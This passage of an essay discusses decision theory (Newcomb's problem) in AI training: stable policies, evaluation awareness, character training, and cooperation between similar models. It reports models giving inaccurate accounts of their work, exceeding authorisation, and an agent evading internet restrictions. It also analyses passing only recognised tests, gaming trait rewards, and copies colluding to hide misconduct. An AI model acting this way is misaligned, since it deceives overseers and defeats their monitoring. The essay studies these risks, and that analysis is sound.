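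Other researchers still look for stable policies, but under weaker assumptions. Proofs that repeated retraining converges require the environment to change only gradually with the policy. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) points out that this condition often fails when the environment contains other agents, who may change their behaviour abruptly, and that a single stable policy may then not exist. The paper therefore lets the agent draw a policy at random at the start of each episode, and examines whether the mixture is stable on average.

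Mandal's answer depends on which alternatives the mixture is compared with. A mixture is *locally* stable if the agent has nothing to gain in the states that its current policies visit, with each state weighted by how often they visit it. His algorithm approaches local stability in any environment. A mixture is *globally* stable if no alternative policy would do better, including policies that lead to states the agent now rarely sees. Mandal constructs an environment in which every mixture falls short of global stability by a fixed amount, so no algorithm can always achieve it.

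Neither kind of stability would help in Newcomb's problem, where the two are the same because there is only one state. Mandal tests each alternative policy in the environment that the current policy produces, holding that environment fixed. Any policy with some chance of one-boxing therefore fails the test, because taking both boxes would have paid more.

### An agent that knows how the predictor works

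The agents discussed so far know nothing about the predictor. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that knows everything about the predictor. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents that sometimes have no good grounds for assigning probabilities. An infra-Bayesian agent works out the least each policy would earn under any hypothesis it hasn't ruled out, and picks the policy for which this minimum is highest.

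In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The predictor has accuracy α, which runs from 0.5 for pure guessing to 1 for perfection. He reads the agent's probability p of one-boxing and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The average reward is therefore

10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

The expected payoff has slope 20α − 11 in p, so the best policy is always to take one box when α is above 0.55 and always to take both when α is below it. At exactly 0.55, every p gives the same expected payoff.

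Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy, and a list of policies with different values of p. The agent calculated the expected reward for each policy and chose the best. Over 1,000 episodes at each level of accuracy, it took one box when accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below, and earned as much as possible.

This confirms that the program works, but it is weak evidence for infra-Bayesianism. As Aryal and colleagues say, the agent had nothing to learn. It also knew exactly what it was facing, so it had no worst case to guard against, and its rule reduced to choosing the policy with the highest expected reward. Any planner that compared whole policies using the same information would have done as well. Aryal and colleagues accept that a follower of EDT would also take one box here, but say that their agent does so "for the correct reason".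 The winnings aren't evidence of this, since the predictor pays the same for either reason.

The agent also earned the highest possible reward in Death in Damascus and a coordination game, where some of the best policies randomise between actions. In one of the paper's experiments the agent does learn from its rewards, but no one predicts what it will do. It would be a much more impressive result if an agent worked out for itself that a predictor was reading its policy, and how accurate the predictor was.

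### The designer's theory and the agent's behaviour

A designer's views about Newcomb's problem make a difference only if they affect the training method. With a standard Newcomb problem and enough training, the methods produce these results:

| How the agent gets its policy | Predictor who knows only p | Predictor who foresees the act with 99% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Standard policy gradient | Both boxes | One box |
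| Learning the value of each act, with estimates that keep up with the policy | Both boxes | One box |
| Repeated retraining | Both boxes | One box |
| Trying out whole policies | One box | One box |
| Policy gradient with the environment's response added | One box | One box |
| Planning over policies with full knowledge of the predictor | One box | One box |

A causalist who trains a thousand programs and keeps whichever earn the most will end up with one-boxers. A supporter of FDT who uses an ordinary policy-gradient method against a predictor who knows p will end up with a two-boxer, and may not understand why, because every update favoured the act that paid more. Neither designer can infer from the result that the program accepts a decision theory. The two-boxer might learn to take one box against a predictor who could foresee its random draws, but only after more training.

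## What follows for training AI models on predicted behaviour?

Companies that train large language models already decide what to do with a model based on its predicted behaviour. Before releasing a model, a company tests it and uses the results to predict how it will behave when people use it. The company then releases the model, retrains it or drops it. As in Newcomb's problem, nothing the model does after release can change the prediction.

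### Release as a reward

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests the model gave inaccurate accounts of its actions, and it tended to go beyond what the user had authorised without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had become less "lazy" about difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised acts.

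OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further by reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Nearly two months later it released GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to OpenAI's own summary of the tests, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which check whether a model acts as people intend. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. So OpenAI is evidently willing to release a model with some failures of the general kind that held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

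Outside testers can also change what a company releases. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of the model that rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening when OpenAI's separate filters were off. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request in that test. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

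Release decisions can shape a model even if it doesn't want to be released. A company that keeps only the versions forecast to behave well is comparing whole policies, and learners that compare whole policies come to take one box. Over many generations, this should produce models that are forecast to behave well, and they will also behave well in use if the forecasts are accurate.

Release decisions aren't pure Newcomb problems, because companies keep monitoring their models. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system flagged the breach after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. If a company catches misconduct as it happens, behaving well benefits the model in the ordinary causal way, so forecasts matter most for acts that nobody would catch in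 time.

### Acts, forecasts and traits

Suppose a developer wants a coding agent to ask before using a tool it doesn't have permission to use. During training, she can't reward what the agent will later do in real use, so she has to reward something else.

A developer could set up test tasks where a model ought to ask permission before using tools, and reward it for asking. If anything distinguishes the tests from real use, the model can ask during the tests and still use tools without permission later.

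She could instead base the reward on a forecaster's estimate of how often the model would ask in real use, with higher estimates bringing higher rewards. The model can then increase its reward by changing whatever the forecaster examines. If the forecaster is reliable however the model would behave, the model can get the reward only by becoming one that asks in real use, which puts it in the position of an agent facing Newcomb's predictor. But if the forecaster examines only test runs, the reward again depends, in effect, on how the model acts in tests.

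Or she could reward signs of a trait or a style of reasoning. The model might score well when it describes itself as careful, or when its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting) mentions the user's permission. It can earn this reward by changing its words without ever asking for permission, even in the tests.

| What the developer rewards | What the model can change to earn it | Can it earn the reward without behaving differently in use? |
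|---|---|---|
| Acts in test situations | What it does in the tests | Yes, if it can recognise the tests |
| A forecast of acts in use | Whatever the forecaster examines | Only if the forecaster is unreliable |
| Signs of a trait or style of reasoning | How it describes itself and reasons in writing | Yes, if the signs don't determine its acts |

Yudkowsky and Soares's distinction between rewarding predicted acts and rewarding a decision procedure is also useful to a developer who isn't worried about fairness. Suppose two models both ask for permission, one because it works out what the user would want and the other because it follows a blunt rule. Rewarding predicted acts would reward both models, while rewarding reasoning about the user would reward the first but not the second. However, rewarding that reasoning would also reward any model that writes the same sentences and then goes ahead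 without asking.

That seems a good reason to reward acts, but tests of acts cover only a few situations, and a trait might guide the model in all the others. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They wanted four open models to be moderately risk-averse, so that each would prefer a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 but turn down a sure $5 for a 75 percent chance of $600. They wrote first-person descriptions of such a character and gave each description to a frozen copy of the model. They then trained the model itself, without the description, to answer open-ended questions as the copy would. For comparison, they trained other copies on answers to multiple-choice gambles.

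Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format, for instance by replacing numerical probabilities with words like "likely" or having the model act through a software tool. Averaged over four such changes, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for the versions trained on gambles. On the two Gemma models, training on gambles worked as well as character training or better. When there was no menu of options, the models trained on gambles often answered in the format they had learned and put the whole budget on the risky option.

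So training that describes a trait can carry over to new situations better than training that rewards particular choices, but not reliably. The comparison also slightly favours character training, since it uses the best of twelve versions. Character training also made all four models express a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which wasn't part of the trait it described.

### Tests that the model can recognise

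A forecast of a model's behaviour becomes less reliable when the model can tell a test from real use. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it has the chance in real use, but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. The developer gives it 50 tests and approves it if she sees no misconduct. If the model recognises each test with probability a, independently of the others, it passes them all with probability a⁵⁰.

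| Probability of recognising a test (a) | Chance that 50 tests expose the model |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 99.5% |
| 0.99 | 39.5% |
| 0.999 | 4.9% |

A model that always behaves well passes every time, whatever the value of a. The forecast can therefore be perfectly reliable about good models and still miss nearly all the bad ones. This is why Neal required Newcomb's predictor to be equally reliable about one-boxers and two-boxers. In the bottom row, a model that misbehaves in use is almost as likely to win approval as one that doesn't, so approval provides almost no training signal for good behaviour.

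Assuming that the tests are independent probably overstates how hard they are to pass. If all 50 share a telltale feature, such as an implausibly convenient password left in a file, a model that notices it once will probably notice it every time. A model with a 90 percent chance of noticing the feature would then have about a 90 percent chance of passing all 50 tests, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help.

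Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, appears to be rising in current models. In the summary that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra was already remarkably aware of being evaluated, according to the newsletter Transformer, which raised the concern that the model might be pretending to behave well in order to pass. But a model can recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. To show that awareness changes behaviour, a developer has to compare how the model behaves when it recognises a test with how it behaves when it doesn't.

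Awareness of being tested is also hard to measure. One common measure is how often a model mentions it, which misses any model that notices without saying so. By this measure, Anthropic found more awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 than in some of its other recent models. Results from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite, but thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, says that Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong. A developer who trained a model not to mention tests would be rewarding silence, which is only a sign of unawareness, and might get a model that recognises tests just as often without saying so.

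A more promising approach is to make tests resemble real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour based on simulated deployment, using internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. If a model can't tell such a simulation from real use, it is like Neal's participant who may be the simulation, except that it needn't reason about its situation or care who gets the money. The same policy produces the model's behaviour in both settings, so it can't behave well only in the test. OpenAI doesn't claim that its simulation is this realistic, and in a later clarification it warned that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

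### What language models answer

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about Newcomb's problem, so researchers can ask them what to do in it. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of such questions. They separated capability questions, which have uncontroversial answers, from attitude questions, whose answers depend on which decision theory one accepts. More capable models tended to give answers more favourable to EDT.

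DTBench, a current benchmark by researchers at Redwood Research, keeps the same division. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 capability questions, on which random guessing scores 40 percent, and 130 attitude questions. The capability questions are now almost too easy for the best models. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues reported in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (August 2026) that Claude Fable 5 had answered 98 percent of them correctly. Their index leaves out the attitude questions.

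*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the link between capability and EDT again when evaluating Claude Opus 4.7. The link doesn't show that EDT is right, because models learn from human writing and from their developers' training, and these influences could produce it without better reasoning. Dhoot and colleagues also changed models' attitudes to decision theory without much effect on general ability. After training for risk aversion, agreement with EDT fell somewhat on all four models and agreement with CDT rose on three, while scores on a general knowledge test stayed within 0.015 of where they started.

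A model that usually agrees with EDT doesn't necessarily follow it, either. Cooper, one of the benchmark's authors, examined the questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. There were 17, excluding some that also measure other things. She thinks EDT and FDT give the same answer on 13 of these, so the model wasn't simply following FDT instead. In one question modelled on the smoking lesion, it picked the equivalent of not smoking, although Cooper thinks both FDT and EDT with the tickle defence recommend smoking.

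The questions she set aside show how hard it is to measure attitudes. In one, an AI assistant checking a program notices that it will produce an agent that acts more like a causalist than an evidentialist. The model being tested must say whether the assistant has to warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 said "No" all four times. The benchmark counts that as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could easily agree that no warning is necessary.

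### Telling models that they are alike

Kundu and colleagues tested choices instead of opinions. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does, so a causalist defects. But if the other player reasons the same way, her choice is evidence of his, much as taking one box is evidence that the box is full.

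Kundu and colleagues model this with a probability b that the other player makes the same change as she does. Otherwise, his choice stays the same. If both were going to defect, switching to cooperation gets her 2 with probability b and 0 otherwise, so her expected payoff is 2b, compared with 1 if she doesn't switch. If both were going to cooperate, switching to defection gives her an expected payoff of b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3, or 3 − 2b, compared with 2 if she doesn't switch. In both cases, cooperation is better when b is above 1/2.

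They gave nine models a similarity score between 0 and 100 percent and sampled each model's choice ten times at every level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a score, the results varied widely:

| Model | Cooperation as the reported similarity rises from 0 to 100 percent |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Rises from never to always, with a sharp switch |
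| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Rises from never to always, more gradually |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from never to always |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Reaches 70 percent at a similarity of 80 percent, then falls to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never cooperates |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices at every level, cooperating slightly more as similarity rises |

The six models that end up always cooperating start doing so at scores between 60 and 80 percent, somewhat above the threshold of 1/2. Ten samples are enough to distinguish "never" from "always", but Haiku's peak of 70 percent is seven cooperative choices out of ten, and that number could easily have been five or nine.

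The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated out of self-interest. Kundu and colleagues used another model to classify the reasoning and found that the player's own payoff mattered in every setting, while concern for the total payoff was mostly absent. Arguments that similar reasoners will choose alike became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 percent of cases. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it couldn't control, as a causalist would.

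These scores were just numbers in a prompt, so Kundu and colleagues next told the models that the scores came from particular tests. Which test they named made little difference. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the score supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored such scores, but at 100 percent similarity DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 percent of the time and Gemma about 67 percent. Coin tosses have nothing to do with how a model chooses, so some of the cooperation is a response to the word "similarity" rather than to evidence about the other player.

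When Kundu and colleagues calculated real similarity scores from five models' answers, the outcome depended heavily on the test. On a very hard knowledge exam, the answers differed so much that the models nearly always defected. With scores from tests of moral reasoning and personality, the models mostly cooperated and achieved about 72 percent of the best result for the group. When models judged their similarity to another model themselves, after reading its answers and explanations, they often rated it much higher than the actual agreement between their answers, most clearly on the knowledge exam.

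### Trust and collusion

A model that acts as others predict could have the advantage that Parfit's hitchhiker lacked. People could rely on its promises if it predictably kept them, and its developer could rely on forecasts of its behaviour. This argument goes further than the results of Kundu and colleagues, who found that several models cooperate in a simple game when told that the other player resembles them.

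The same cooperation may be bad for everyone else. In the story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name, the prisoners cooperate by keeping quiet, and the police lose their case. A developer who asks one copy of a model to report another's misconduct could be in the same position as the police if each copy expects the other to keep quiet when it does. Kundu and colleagues warn, but do not show, that similar agents may collude against users or third parties, and that agents which behave alike may fail together, for instance in financial markets. Asianet Newsable reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026. This shows that many agents can go wrong together, but not that any of them acted because it expected the others to make the same choice.

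There is better evidence for another drawback, which is that someone can manipulate a model by falsely claiming to be similar to it. If a model cooperates because of matching coin tosses, a dishonest trading partner could invent a high matching score and then defect.

Dhoot and colleagues want risk-averse models because a misaligned model might then accept a modest, certain payment for cooperating with people instead of gambling on a rebellion. But they worry that an agent that treats its choice as evidence of what its many copies will choose might become closer to risk-neutral, since the copies' independent gambles average out. They therefore welcome the small shift towards CDT that their training produced.

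Whether this drift happens depends on what the copies care about. With the attitude to risk that Dhoot and colleagues chose, a 50% chance of $100 is worth about $38 to a single agent, so it prefers a sure $40. If 100 copies each face a separate gamble and each cares about the total, the gambles are worth $3,800 (100 × $38) and the sure payments are worth $4,000, so the copies still refuse to gamble. But if the copies pool their winnings and each cares only about its own hundredth of the pool, the gamble is worth almost $50 to each copy, so they all take it.

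Training a model to reason like an evidentialist looks like a difficult way to make it trustworthy without collusion, because the reasoning that leads it to take one box also leads it to cooperate with its copies. Rewarding acts gives a developer more control. She can reward the model for keeping its promises to users and penalise it for covering up for its copies, without teaching it any general view about what its choices are evidence for. Nobody has shown that keeping promises and covering up for copies stay separate under training, and the unplanned preference for immediate rewards in Dhoot and colleagues' models suggests that she should check.
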